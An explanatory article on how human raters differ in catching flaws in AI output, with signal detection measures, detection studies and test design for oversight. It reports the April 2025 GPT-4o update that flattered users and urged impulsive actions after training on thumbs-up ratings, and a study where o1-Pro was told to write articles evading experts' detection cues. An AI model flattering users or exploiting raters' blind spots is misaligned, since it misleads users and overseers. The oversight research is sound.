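# Differences in what human raters notice, and how to use them in overseeing AI

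## What human raters are asked to catch

Companies that build AI systems depend on people to judge what the systems produce. A rater is anyone a developer, researcher or client pays or asks to do this, such as a contractor who compares two chatbot answers or a radiologist who reads a machine-written report. The raters for a task are its rater pool. A flaw is anything a rater ought to catch, such as a factual error, a harmful passage, an unsafe action or an artifact (a trace showing that a machine made the text, image, sound or video).

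Different raters miss different flaws. One person notices an odd phrase, another notices a shadow that falls the wrong way, and a third notices neither. If these differences are stable, a developer can measure them and choose raters whose strengths complement each other. If they are mostly due to luck or inattention, it would be better to buy more ratings from anyone careful.

### Where ratings enter AI development

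The most familiar use of human raters is quality evaluation. Raters score a system's answers for correctness, helpfulness or tone, and the developer uses the scores to compare versions. If raters miss a flaw, the score is too high, and the developer may release a worse version.

A missed flaw does more harm in preference data, because training multiplies it. Raters pick the better of two responses, or users press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and the developer trains the model towards what people preferred. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that during reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, the model writes responses to a prompt, and the company rates them by a set of reward signals, then changes the model to make higher-rated responses more likely. Training doesn't penalize a flaw that raters overlook, and it rewards one that they mistake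 for a strength, so the model produces more of it.

Red-teaming means searching for inputs that make an AI system fail or do harm. If the team misses a failure, it stays in the released system until a user or an attacker finds it. The last use is oversight of a system in use, where a person checks outputs or actions and can correct or stop them. If the person misses an error, it takes effect immediately, as when a bank wrongly refuses a loan or faulty code runs. The European Data Protection Supervisor (2025), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, considers that merely including a human is unlikely to prevent wrongful or harmful outcomes, often because the organisation has set up the role badly or the person lacks control over the system.

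Several of these uses went wrong together at OpenAI in April 2025, when the company released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Before launch, the automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. OpenAI weighed these few subjective reports against the favourable results and launched the update, then began to withdraw it within days. It later called the launch the wrong decision.

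A handful of people had noticed something that didn't show up in the averages. But this is a single case told in hindsight, and testers may well feel a similar unease before launches that turn out fine. OpenAI doesn't say how often that happens, so nobody can tell how much weight a lone tester's doubt deserves.

### Two different tasks

Researchers who study what people notice in AI output have mostly given raters one of two tasks. One is to tell whether a machine made something. The other is to find what is wrong with something the rater knows or assumes a machine made.

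Recognising AI output and finding errors in it are overlapping tasks, because some artifacts, such as a six-fingered hand in a picture, are both mistakes and signs of AI. But a wrong dose in a fluent medical summary doesn't show that a machine wrote it, and an essay full of words typical of chatbots may be entirely correct. A person who is good at recognising machine prose may therefore be no use for checking doses.

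Most studies of individual differences test whether people can spot fakes, not whether they can find errors in an AI's output. One practical reason is that researchers already know which pictures were generated, whereas an expert must first spend time establishing which errors an output contains. Oversight mostly requires finding errors, and evidence about who spots fakes is only indirect evidence about who can do that. Some research does study error detection itself. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) analyses how overseers detect inaccurate and unfair outputs, and *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* reports two online experiments that measured how well participants could validate information an AI system had extracted.

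### Hits, false alarms and d'

The same scoring terms apply to both tasks. Each item is either flawed or sound, and in studies of the first task, "flawed" means machine-made. Flagging a flawed item is a hit, and letting it pass is a miss. Flagging a sound item is a false alarm. The hit rate is the share of flawed items that the rater flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound items flagged.

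A hit rate by itself says little, since a rater who flags everything scores 100%. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that grew up around problems of this kind, splits performance into two quantities. Sensitivity is how well a rater separates flawed from sound items, whatever their general readiness to flag. Response bias is that general readiness, whatever the item. The usual measure of sensitivity is d' (read "d-prime"):

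d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The formula assumes that every item gives the rater some impression of being flawed, stronger for some items than others. Impressions from sound items form one bell curve, and impressions from flawed items form another of the same width, further to the right. The rater flags any item whose impression passes a threshold. The distance between the two peaks is d', and response bias depends on where the threshold is. A common measure of bias is the criterion, c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)], which is zero for an unbiased rater, positive for one reluctant to flag and negative for one eager to flag.

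The human results in Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, provide a worked example. Each of 1,667 adults judged 20 portraits, half of them real photographs and half made by ChatGPT-4o or Google's Imagen 3. They recognised 84.7% of the generated portraits and wrongly called 14.3% of the real ones AI. Since z(0.847) is 1.02 and z(0.143) is −1.07, d' is 1.02 + 1.07 = 2.09. The criterion is 0.02, almost exactly neutral. A d' of 0 is equivalent to guessing. For an unbiased rater who sees equal numbers of each kind, a d' of 1 corresponds to 69% correct answers, 2 to 84% and 3 to 93%.

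Kim and colleagues gave the same portraits to AI models, and the results for one of them, Claude Opus 4.8, show why a measure of detection has to include false alarms. The model labelled 96.2% of the generated portraits as AI, well above the human figure, but it also gave that label to 68.2% of the real photographs. Its high hit rate came from a bias toward the AI label, and its d' is only about 1.3.

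The distinction also matters for training. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) gave 32 analysts a 30-minute course on telling real images from generated ones. Over 2,544 judgements, accuracy rose by 9 percentage points, mostly because the analysts recognised real images 14.2 points more often. An employer who saw only the accuracy figure might think the course had taught them to catch many more fakes.

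The same two quantities, sensitivity and the threshold for objecting, apply to the second task. Langer and colleagues argue that features of the task, the AI system and the person affect both. An overseer who approves nearly everything may have poor sensitivity, or may notice the problems but set a very high threshold for objecting. Better instructions or incentives might move the threshold, but they will not by themselves enable overseers to see errors they could not see before.

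### Level and profile

Two raters can differ in level, where one is better at catching every type of flaw, or in profile, where each is better at catching some types. A rater's detection profile is their chance of catching each type of flaw.

Suppose two raters check generated pictures for two types of flaw, bad anatomy and impossible lighting. Rater A catches 90% of the anatomy flaws and 30% of the lighting flaws, and Rater B does the reverse. If the two types are equally common, both raters catch 60% of flaws overall, and a manager who looks only at the overall score will treat the raters as interchangeable.

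A single sensitivity score would also hide the difference between A and B from the manager. Suppose each raises a false alarm on 10% of pictures without flaws. Their overall sensitivity, d', is 1.53 for both, but A's is 2.56 for anatomy and 0.76 for lighting, and B's figures are the reverse. The overall score also depends on the mix of flaws in the test. If three quarters of the flaws are anatomical, A catches 75% of them all and B catches 45%, so A looks like the better rater even though neither has changed.

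The two types are only examples, and one is becoming outdated. In CBS News' *Can you spot an AI image?* (July 2026), an AI expert says distorted fingers and other obvious signs have largely disappeared as the technology has improved. A profile always applies to particular flaws from particular systems.

For a single rater on an even mix, A and B are equally good. The difference between them matters once several people rate the same item, because B can catch what A misses. A majority vote may still discard what B catches, because it flags an item only if more than half of the raters do. An any-flag rule keeps it, since one flag is enough.

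### How well people do on average

On the first task, recent averages are low. *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, an analysis by Das for the research group Epoch AI, reports that US adults identify images from early versions of the image generator Midjourney about 71% of the time, but those from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time. If the 54% is a hit rate, it amounts to guessing only if the same people also call about 54% of real photographs AI-generated. If they mislabelled only 10% of real photographs, their d' would be about 1.4. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, by Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, uses a larger data set from an online quiz and reports that 62% of about 287,000 judgements by more than 12,500 people were correct.

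*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 that asked people to tell machine-made from human-made text, images or voices. Seventeen, with 2,285 participants, reported no confidence that people beat chance. Six, with 916 participants, concluded that people can beat chance, and seven drew no explicit conclusion. Voices were easiest to judge, with all three estimates of accuracy statistically above 50%, compared with three of seven for images and two of 24 for text.

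The accuracy figures in the review range from 28% to 100%, and both extremes should be interpreted with care. The 100% comes from two poetry experts who each identified the AI-generated poem. The 28% is a hit rate, measuring how often 20 language instructors recognised a machine translation, and a strong tendency to answer "human" could produce it. The intervals around the estimates are also a problem, because Ramos used the number of raters as the sample size, regardless of how many items each rater judged. In one study, two raters of application essays were right 97% and 99% of the time, but with a sample size of two, even a perfect score can't be statistically above 50%. Some studies therefore appear to show chance performance because they used few raters.

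Raters also perform well above chance on some tasks. The 1,667 adults in the portrait study averaged 85%, which Kim and colleagues attribute partly to the clean, narrow task and suggest may also reflect people learning the signs of synthetic media. In *Modeling Human Responses to Multimodal AI Content*, Shen, Fan and colleagues (2025) had 785 people judge online posts. Sensitivity (d') ranged from 0.87 for text-only social media posts to 2.83 for those that combined text and pictures, where a mismatch between the two often revealed that the content was machine-made. An unbiased rater with the average d' of 1.64 would be right 79% of the time, so their description of that average as slightly better than random guessing understates it.

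People can differ widely in ability even when their average accuracy is close to chance. Suppose nine people in ten guess and the tenth is right 90% of the time. The average is 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 90% = 54%, the same as in a pool where everyone is right 54% of the time. A developer would want to treat these two pools very differently, but would need each person's scores to tell them apart. Most of the studies in the review published pooled figures, so its estimates assume, as Ramos acknowledges, that everyone within a study has about the same ability.

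When researchers publish scores by person or by group, the scores often vary widely. In the portrait study, accuracy fell from about 88% among people in their twenties to about 66% among those in their sixties. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) tested nine people on articles, half of them machine-written. The four who seldom or never wrote with AI recognised 56.7% of the machine-written articles and mistook 51.7% of the human-written ones for machine-written, a d' of about 0.1. The five who often wrote with AI recognised 92.7% of the machine-written articles and misjudged 4.0% of the human-written ones, a d' of 3.2. Pooling all nine gives an accuracy of about 76%, well above the first group's and well below the second's.

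A single good score is weak evidence of ability. Someone who guesses on 20 items will get 14 or more right about 6% of the time, so a pool of a thousand guessers will contain nearly 60 people who look talented. A real difference between raters has to show up again when the same people judge new items.

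## Evidence that people notice different flaws

If people notice different things, raters who judge several sets of items should not all do well on the same sets. Russell and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence of this. Their comparison of people who often write with AI and people who don't was the first of five rounds. The five frequent users, whom they call experts, went on to judge 300 articles each, though their task was to recognise machine-written text rather than to find errors.

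### Five experts and 300 articles

Each round had 60 non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words. Half came from American publications such as the *New York Times* and *Scientific American*, and a language model wrote the other half from the same titles and subtitles. The experts didn't see the titles, because matching titles would have revealed the pairs. For each article, they gave a verdict, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, marked the passages that had influenced them and explained their reasoning in a paragraph. They received no feedback on which verdicts were wrong.

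The machine-written half changed from round to round. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote it in round one and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in round two. In round three GPT-4o wrote the articles, then paraphrased them sentence by sentence to disguise them. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-Pro wrote the articles for round four. For round five the researchers paid the experts to list the clues they looked for, compiled the lists into a guidebook and told o1-Pro to write articles that a reader with the guidebook would not recognize as machine-written. They call these articles "humanized". All three models date from 2024, and later models may leave different clues.

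The table gives each person's hit rate, with the false-alarm rate in brackets, both in per cent. A single article is worth 3.3 points.

| Round | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 | Annotator 4 | Annotator 5 | Majority of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: GPT-4o | 96.7 (3.3) | 96.7 (0) | 86.7 (6.7) | 90.0 (6.7) | 93.3 (0) | 100 (0) |
| 2: Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100 (0) | 80.0 (30.0) | 100 (0) | 96.7 (13.3) | 93.3 (6.7) | 100 (0) |
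| 3: GPT-4o, paraphrased | 100 (0) | 86.7 (10.0) | 93.3 (0) | 100 (10.0) | 93.3 (0) | 100 (0) |
| 4: o1-Pro | 96.7 (6.7) | 90.0 (10.0) | 16.7 (0) | 100 (0) | 93.3 (0) | 96.7 (0) |
| 5: o1-Pro, humanized | 90.0 (23.3) | 86.7 (10.0) | 0 (3.3) | 100 (0) | 93.3 (0) | 100 (0) |
| All rounds | 96.7 (6.7) | 88.0 (12.0) | 59.3 (2.0) | 97.3 (6.0) | 93.3 (1.3) | 99.3 (0) |

Annotators 2 and 3 are the clearest sign that people differ in what they detect. In the Claude round, Annotator 3 got all 60 articles right and Annotator 2 got 45. Annotator 2 did better in the o1-Pro round, with 54 right to Annotator 3's 35. Gaps this large in opposite directions are very unlikely to be luck. Annotator 3 also failed again on 30 new o1-Pro articles in round five, so the weakness wasn't confined to one batch.

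The experts are not typical of people who write with AI. One stood out in a pilot with five raters, and the other four were chosen from ten more people who edited AI-generated text and used language models often. The researchers gave these ten candidates five articles that most of the pilot group had got wrong. To be chosen, a candidate had to get at least four right and then score at least 90% on the whole first round. Six failed despite having the relevant experience. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) also found that people who used language models often were no better at recognising AI text than people who seldom did. Since experience alone is a poor guide, a developer looking for people who can detect AI text well would have to test them.

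This screening partly guaranteed high expert scores in round one. Rounds two to five are a fairer test because the researchers didn't choose anyone for their performance on those articles. Five people are still far too few to show how common such differences are.

### What the experts attended to

The written explanations suggest that the five annotators looked for different things. Annotator 1 was the only one to notice that the models kept reusing the same names. The name Emily or Sarah appears in 63.3% of the GPT-4o articles and 70% of the Claude articles. Annotators 2 and 3 looked at grammar and at the models' habit of listing examples in threes, and Annotator 2 also relied more than the others on words typical of AI. Annotator 4 considered how an article flowed, how specific its details were and why someone had written it. Annotator 5 asked whether the quotations sounded like real speech.

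The researchers had GPT-4o sort the 1,500 expert explanations by the kind of clue they mention. Vocabulary comes up in 53.1% of them, sentence structure in 35.9%, grammar in 24.8%, originality in 23.7% and quotations in 22.3%. Only 7.2% mention factual accuracy. One expert noticed that an article wrongly gave "quad axel" as another name for the backflip, but these readers mostly reached their verdicts without checking whether the articles were true, so their scores don't show how well they would catch false claims.

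The four people in round one who seldom or never wrote with AI looked at some of the same features as the experts but misread them. They took any fancy or uncommon word as a sign of AI, while the experts knew which words the models overused, such as "testament" and "crucial". They also took correct grammar as a sign of a human author, although the human writers made more grammatical errors than the models.

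A mistake can suggest AI in one medium and a human in another. *Organic or Diffused* (Ha, Passananti et al., 2024) tested 13 professional artists experienced at identifying AI images, 3,803 other professional artists, and 177 crowdworkers. The crowdworkers generally couldn't tell human art from AI images. The 13 experts did very well, but they often took a human artist's mistakes or limited skill as evidence of AI. In prose, Russell's experts treated small errors as a sign of a human author, and they were usually right. A rater who applies a rule from one medium to the other could raise more false alarms than someone with no rule.

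### When a favourite cue fails

Annotator 3's results are close to a natural experiment. Annotator 3 caught 93.3% of the paraphrased GPT-4o articles, but only 16.7% of the o1-Pro articles and none of the humanized ones. Unlike the earlier models, o1-Pro used contractions and informal words such as "just" and "actually", which Annotator 3 took as signs of a human author. Annotator 3 mentioned formality in none of the explanations from rounds two and three, 66.7% of those from round four, and 83.3% of those from round five.

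Part of the drop was a change in response bias. Annotator 3 called 55 of the 60 articles human in round four and 59 of the 60 in round five. Sensitivity also fell, with d' going from about 3.5 in round three to about 1.2 in round four. These estimates add half an item to the count of flags and one to the number of articles, a common correction because a rate of zero makes d' infinite. In round five, Annotator 3 flagged only one article, which was human. That is too little to estimate d' from, but it gives no sign of any remaining ability to detect AI articles.

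The other four experts performed about as well as before, with hit rates between 86.7% and 100% in the last two rounds. The majority verdict was right on 119 of those 120 articles. Russell and colleagues credit the variety of cues within the group, which probably helped. But the other four were also very good individually, so Annotator 3's failure could only change a verdict if two of them got the same article wrong.

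In one case, three of the five experts missed an o1-Pro article about a new telescope and the search for a hidden planet, so the majority vote overruled the two who correctly flagged it. One of those two must have been Annotator 4, who caught every o1-Pro article. The three who missed it were the ones who concentrated most on vocabulary and sentence structure. This is a single article, but raters who rely on the same cues may tend to make the same mistakes.

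Annotator 2's trouble with Claude is harder to interpret. This annotator caught 29 of 30 AI-written articles in round one, but only 24 of 30 in round two, when Claude wrote them. Russell and colleagues suggest that Annotator 2 had never used Claude and so didn't know which words it overuses. Three other experts had never used Claude either, yet each caught at least 29 of its 30 articles. If that explanation is right, unfamiliarity hurt only the person who relied most on vocabulary. However, a gap of five articles would arise by chance about one time in ten.

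Annotator 2's false alarms changed more, falling from nine of the 30 human articles in the Claude round to three in each later round. A general reliance on vocabulary might explain the nine, since 31% of the experts' explanations for false alarms mention vocabulary, typically because a human journalist had used a word like "delve". Unfamiliarity with Claude's vocabulary can't explain them, because Claude didn't write those articles.

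### Stable errors without skill

People can also differ consistently when none of them is good at the task. *Idiosyncratic biases in the perception of medical images* (2022) reports two experiments on whether radiologists misjudge images in their own characteristic ways.

In the first, 13 radiologists and 11 untrained students saw a simulated tumour on a real mammogram background for half a second. The tumour was one of 147 shapes arranged in a sequence, each slightly different from the next. Each person then used the arrow keys to adjust another shape until it seemed to match, and did this 255 times. The researchers recorded how far each answer was from the correct shape, and in which direction.

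To test whether a person's errors were more than noise, the researchers randomly split that person's trials into two halves. They averaged the errors for each small group of neighbouring shapes in each half, then correlated the two sets of averages. Over 1,000 random splits, the average correlation was 0.37 for the radiologists, so someone who misjudged a shape in one half tended to misjudge it the same way in the other. The correlation between halves from different radiologists was only 0.22. The students' figures were 0.30 and 0.17, even though they could tell the shapes apart about as well as the radiologists.

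The figures for this task suggest that the radiologists' errors were more shared than individual, although the researchers conclude that individual differences outweigh what the observers have in common. The correlation between people, 0.22, measures the shared part of the errors, and the extra 0.15 within a person measures the individual part. By this reckoning, about three fifths of the repeatable error pattern was common to all the radiologists, and a second radiologist would often have repeated the first one's mistakes.

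The second experiment is closer to judging AI output. Seven radiologists and five untrained people saw 50 real scans of lesions and 50 generated by a neural network, and rated how real each one looked from 0 to 10. They saw 40 of the images twice, but a technical fault made one of these unusable. The radiologists tended to repeat their own errors, which had a correlation of 0.56 between the first and second viewings, compared with 0.22 between different radiologists. But they could barely tell real scans from generated ones, with an average d' of only 0.27, where 0 is guessing.

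Some of that consistency may be ordinary response bias. The researchers measured error as the distance between a rating and the truth, which they set at 10 for a real scan and 0 for a generated one. Someone who tends to rate scans as real will have large errors on generated scans and small errors on real ones both times they see them, even without noticing anything distinctive in a particular image. The researchers stretched each person's ratings to fill the whole scale, but this doesn't remove the bias. People also saw the repeated images within the same session and may have remembered some of their answers.

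A stable bias is different from complementary skill, where each rater catches flaws that the other misses. If two readers each have a d' of 0.27 and their errors are independent, averaging their ratings raises d' only to about 0.38. The researchers suggest pairing radiologists whose biases differ, so that their errors cancel out, but they didn't test any pairs.

Differences in response bias can easily look like differences in perception. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, collected 2,318 judgements of news articles from 1,054 people, who couldn't reliably tell machine-written articles from human ones. The study still found two clusters of participants, labelled "Skeptics" and "Believers". These labels describe response strategies, and two groups can differ in strategy even if neither detects more. With an average of about two judgements per person, the study also couldn't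 have established what any individual tends to detect.

### Types of flaw in images

Measuring detection profiles requires a list of flaw types. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025) proposes five for pictures of people. The researchers developed the list while running a public online test in which 50,444 people judged whether images were real or AI-generated. The researchers themselves labelled the artifacts in 218 of the generated images that fewer than 80% of viewers judged correctly. They also invited participants to say why an image looked AI-generated, and used GPT-3.5 to sort the 34,675 comments.

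| Type of artifact | Examples | Hard images containing it | Comments mentioning it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomical | Extra fingers, an overlong neck | 51.4% | 61% |
| Stylistic | Waxy skin, a cinematic look | 39.0% | 30% |
| Functional | Slack guitar strings, a strap that merges into a jacket, garbled lettering | 58.7% | 21% |
| Physical | Shadows in conflicting directions, a wrong reflection | 9.2% | 15% |
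| Sociocultural | Swimwear at a funeral, incorrect military uniform | 5.5% | 4% |

Functional artifacts were the most common type in these images, but only about a fifth of the comments mentioned them. They also took longer to see. When viewers had unlimited time instead of one second, accuracy rose by 18% for images with functional artifacts and by 11% for those with anatomical or stylistic ones. Functional flaws often sit away from the main subject, and noticing them can take some knowledge of the object, such as how a tennis racket is strung. A guitarist might well spot the slack strings first, but this is a guess, since the researchers collected no information about participants' occupations or hobbies.

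The two percentage columns are not strictly comparable. The comments cover all the images, including easy ones with obvious faults in hands or faces, while the researchers' labels cover only hard ones. This difference could account for some of the apparent neglect of functional flaws.

The study provides little evidence about individuals. Among people who judged at least ten images, 34% got nine or more of their first ten right, and Kamali and colleagues point out that only about 1% would do so by guessing. A better comparison is a group in which everyone is right 75% of the time, close to the study's average. About 24% of that group would score nine or ten. The gap suggests that some people were better than others. It doesn't show that they were better at different things, and three quarters of participants saw 16 images or fewer, too few to measure each person's accuracy on all five types.

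Joslin, Wang and Hao give a more detailed list for portraits in *Double Face*. They asked 185 crowdworkers to draw boxes around anything suspicious in 200 generated faces and 100 real ones, and to describe what was wrong. Fifteen people examined each image. The researchers grouped the marked areas into 15 locations, ten on the face and neck and five elsewhere, such as earrings and clothes. Workers collectively marked the ears in 65% of generated portraits and 28% of real ones. Where the person wore earrings, the figures were 85% and about 6%. Eyes, noses and mouths attracted about as much suspicion in real faces as in generated ones, so someone who concentrated on the middle of the face would have had little to tell them apart by.

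To remove mistakes, Joslin and colleagues kept an area only if boxes from at least four people overlapped there. This also removed anything that only one to three people marked. If one worker in ten can see a certain flaw, the chance that four or more of 15 workers will mark it is under 6%. The 15 locations are useful as a list of flaw types, but they were selected for agreement, so a study of how people differ would need the unfiltered boxes.

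*Unveiling Perceptual Artifacts* (2026) takes the opposite approach. It has a newer list of seven categories, and 12 annotators outlined the artifacts in images from 13 generators. Different annotators went over each image in three successive rounds to make the record more complete, which would be unnecessary if one careful person could see everything. Lists for other media would need other categories. For example, commenters in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) also cite voice quality.

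Raters can also seem to notice different artifacts when they are only using a scale differently. In *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026), annotators first scored each generated image from 1 to 5 for realism and absence of artifacts. Their scores were far apart on 62.2% of the images. When they instead marked the regions that looked wrong, the paper's measure of strong disagreement fell to zero. At least in this study, most of the disagreement came from having to turn an impression into a number. Asking two raters to mark the flaws they see is a useful check before concluding that they notice different ones.

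### Translators looking for errors

*MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025) is closer to what oversight requires because it is about finding errors. Eighteen professional translators marked the errors in machine-translated news articles. They then went over a set of existing marks, either their own or a colleague's, without knowing whose they were, and could add, change or delete marks.

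Translators who rechecked their own error markings found 30.1% more errors in Chinese-English translations and 41.0% more in English-German, so much of what a person misses is evidently a lapse they can correct by looking again. Those who rechecked a colleague's markings found 59.2% and 54.6% more. They had also marked the same translations once before, so the differences of about 29 and 14 percentage points come from having another person do the checking.

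That other person may have noticed different errors, or may have defined errors differently. The translators deleted 25.3% and 20.9% of their colleagues' marks, compared with 10.9% and 10.2% of their own, so they disagreed with some of their colleagues' marks. Without an answer key, nobody can tell how much of the difference came from noticing and how much from personal standards.

The same study includes a small test that did have known answers. The researchers planted false error marks in one document for each language pair and counted how many the translators left in place. The median translator left 8.8% for Chinese-English and 13.5% for English-German, but one left 78.8%. Even among professionals who do this work regularly, a few accepted most of the marks they were supposed to check.

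### Do people use the cues they report?

Much of the evidence about cues comes from people's own explanations, and people can reach a verdict first and look for reasons afterwards. Annotator 3 may have decided that o1-Pro's articles were human because of their informal language, or may have felt that they were human and then cited the contractions to justify it. The explanations would look much the same in either case.

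People can also sincerely report cues that are misleading. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) summarises research in which people treated first-person pronouns and mentions of family as signs of a human writer, although AI-written profiles contain them too. AI faces looked real because they had the features people associated with real photographs, and the people who made the most mistakes were the most confident. AI models have a similar problem. Kim and colleagues collected 3,738 one-sentence reasons from the models that judged their portraits, and found that the cues in those reasons matched the model's verdict better than they matched the truth about the image.

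A stronger test is to remove a cue and see whether performance falls. Russell's third round did this for the repeated names, such as Emily and Sarah, that Annotator 1 had noticed. Because invented names had been easy to spot in the earlier rounds, the researchers told GPT-4o to use names from the human articles, which should have removed that clue. Annotator 1 still caught all 30 machine-written articles, so this reader didn't need the names, though they may have been a real clue.

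In round five, o1-Pro had instructions to avoid everything in the experts' guidebook, and it partly succeeded. Vocabulary appears in 57.1% of the experts' correct explanations for ordinary o1-Pro articles and 42.3% of those for humanized ones. Yet the hit rates of Annotators 4 and 5 didn't change, while Annotator 1's fell by only two articles and Annotator 2's by one. Some cues survived, and the experts found others, such as the model's habit of giving people titles like "Dr." and "Prof." much more often than journalists do. The guidebook was therefore an incomplete account of how these people recognised AI text, and teaching it to new raters might pass on only part of the skill.

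The informal style of the o1-Pro articles seems to have misled Annotator 3, but nobody tested this by making the articles more formal. An experimenter could write out the contractions, replace the informal words and leave everything else alone. If Annotator 3 then began to recognise the articles as AI-generated while the other experts' verdicts stayed the same, that would be good evidence that Annotator 3 had been relying on formality.

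## Testing what each rater can detect

Raters' own accounts of what they look for are a poor guide to what they catch, so a developer who wants to assign work based on what each rater catches has to measure it. One way is to use seeded items, which are test items with known answers mixed into a rater's ordinary work. Raters who can't tell which items are seeded will probably judge them with their usual care.

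### Building the test

Suppose a developer employs people to find errors in AI-written medical summaries. It first decides which flaws matter, such as wrong numbers, omitted warnings and claims that the patient's notes don't support. A developer testing raters on generated pictures could start from the five types of artifact that Kamali and colleagues list. The list has to be short because each extra type of flaw makes the test longer.

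Each test item needs a verified answer. This is easy when the task is to recognise AI output, because the developer knows where each item came from. When the task is to find errors, the developer can plant them, for example by changing a dose in a summary that two clinicians have checked. The answer is then certain, but a planted error may be easier or harder to see than the ones a model makes. The developer can instead collect the model's own errors, but experts must find them first. If the experts miss an error and label the item sound, a rater who correctly flags it is scored as raising a false alarm. If several good raters flag the same "sound" item, the developer should recheck the answer before marking them down.

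The test needs unflawed items as well as flawed ones, because d' depends on the false-alarm rate. Ideally, each flawed item has an unflawed twin that is otherwise identical, and no rater sees both. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) used a similar design for voices in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*. They had recordings of 40 speakers and an AI clone of each voice, and every participant heard 20 of the real speakers and the clones of the other 20. A few unmistakable items are also worth adding to identify raters who aren't paying attention.

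Test items should resemble the rater's ordinary work. In the portrait study by Kim and colleagues, people recognised 88.9% of the Imagen 3 portraits as AI-generated, but 80.4% of those from ChatGPT-4o. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) concludes that detection depends on the viewer and the viewing device as well as the generator. It also notes that a test with equal numbers of real and generated portraits differs from settings where nobody knows how common the generated ones are. If flaws are rare in a rater's ordinary work, the rater may become less ready to flag them. In theory, this changes response bias but not d', which is one reason to score raters by d' rather than accuracy.

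For each rater, the developer calculates a false-alarm rate from the sound items, a hit rate for each type of flaw, and from these a d' for each type. If raters only flag items and don't say what is wrong, all the types share one false-alarm rate. It then cancels out when the developer compares two types:

d'(numbers) − d'(warnings) = z(hit rate for numbers) − z(hit rate for warnings)

Some days later, the developer repeats the whole test with a second set of new items.

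### How few items mislead

A d' from a short test can be badly wrong. Its standard error, which is the typical distance between the score and the rater's true sensitivity, is approximately

√{ H(1 − H) / [n₁ × φ(z(H))²] + F(1 − F) / [n₂ × φ(z(F))²] }

Here H is the hit rate, F is the false-alarm rate, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of flawed and sound items, and φ is the height of the standard bell curve at the given point. For an unbiased rater near chance who judges n items of each kind, the formula simplifies to √(π/n), which is about 0.40 for 20 flawed and 20 sound items.

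| Flawed items, with as many sound ones | Standard error when d' is near 0 | Standard error when d' is near 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| 20 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| 50 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| 300 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

On a test with 20 items of each kind, about one guesser in 20 will score above 0.78 or below −0.78.

Comparisons between a rater's scores on two types of flaw are just as uncertain. If the rater judges 20 flawed items of each type, the difference between the two d' scores has a standard error of about 0.4, even when both types share the same sound items. A gap of 0.7 between the scores for wrong numbers and omitted warnings could easily be due to chance.

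Halving the standard error takes four times as many items. For the medical summaries, 50 flawed items of each of the three types plus 100 sound ones would reduce the standard error of a difference to about 0.25. That makes 250 items, or 500 with the second set. At two minutes per summary, all 500 would take each rater nearly 17 hours. At ten seeded items a day, the test would take 50 working days, and the developer might replace the model before it ended.

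### Reliability and attenuation

Raters' scores differ partly because the raters differ and partly through luck. Reliability is the share of the differences that would reappear on a second, equivalent test, with differences measured as variance, the square of the standard deviation:

reliability = variance of true sensitivity / variance of observed scores

The observed variance is the true variance plus the square of the standard error. Suppose the true d' in a rater pool has a standard deviation of 0.5. On a test with 20 items of each kind, the reliability is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.16), or about 0.6. In a pool of more similar people, with a standard deviation of 0.2, the same test has a reliability of only 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.16), or 0.2. Reliability therefore depends on both the test and the pool, so a developer can't just use a figure from someone else's study. The developer can estimate reliability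 for its own pool by correlating raters' scores on the two sets of items.

Low reliability also hides relationships. If two tests are noisy, the scores will correlate weakly even when the underlying abilities go closely together. Psychologists call this attenuation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

With a true correlation of 0.8 and reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, the observed correlation will be about 0.28. A researcher can use the formula in reverse to estimate the true correlation, but this multiplies the margin of error by the same factor as the estimate, so it doesn't make a weak study stronger.

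### Separating a profile from luck

In the study by Shen and colleagues, people were much better at judging social media posts that combined text and pictures than text-only ones. A rater with the same gap has no special talent for combined posts, because people in general find them easier. A rater's profile is distinctive where their results differ from what you would expect given their overall skill and the difficulty of each type. Statisticians call this difference a rater-by-type interaction.

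Suppose the average d' in a pool of raters is 2.0 for anatomical flaws and 1.0 for lighting flaws. A rater who scores 2.5 and 1.5 is half a point better than average at both, which is a difference in level. A rater who scores 1.5 on both has an average level, but is half a point worse than expected on anatomy and half a point better on lighting.

Luck alone will give every rater departures like these on a single test, so the developer uses the second set of items to check which are real. The developer calculates each rater's departures on both sets and correlates them across the pool. The correlation will be close to zero if the departures were luck and positive if raters have real profiles. This check needs a fair number of raters, because chance often produces a correlation of 0.3 with ten raters but typically only about 0.1 with 100.

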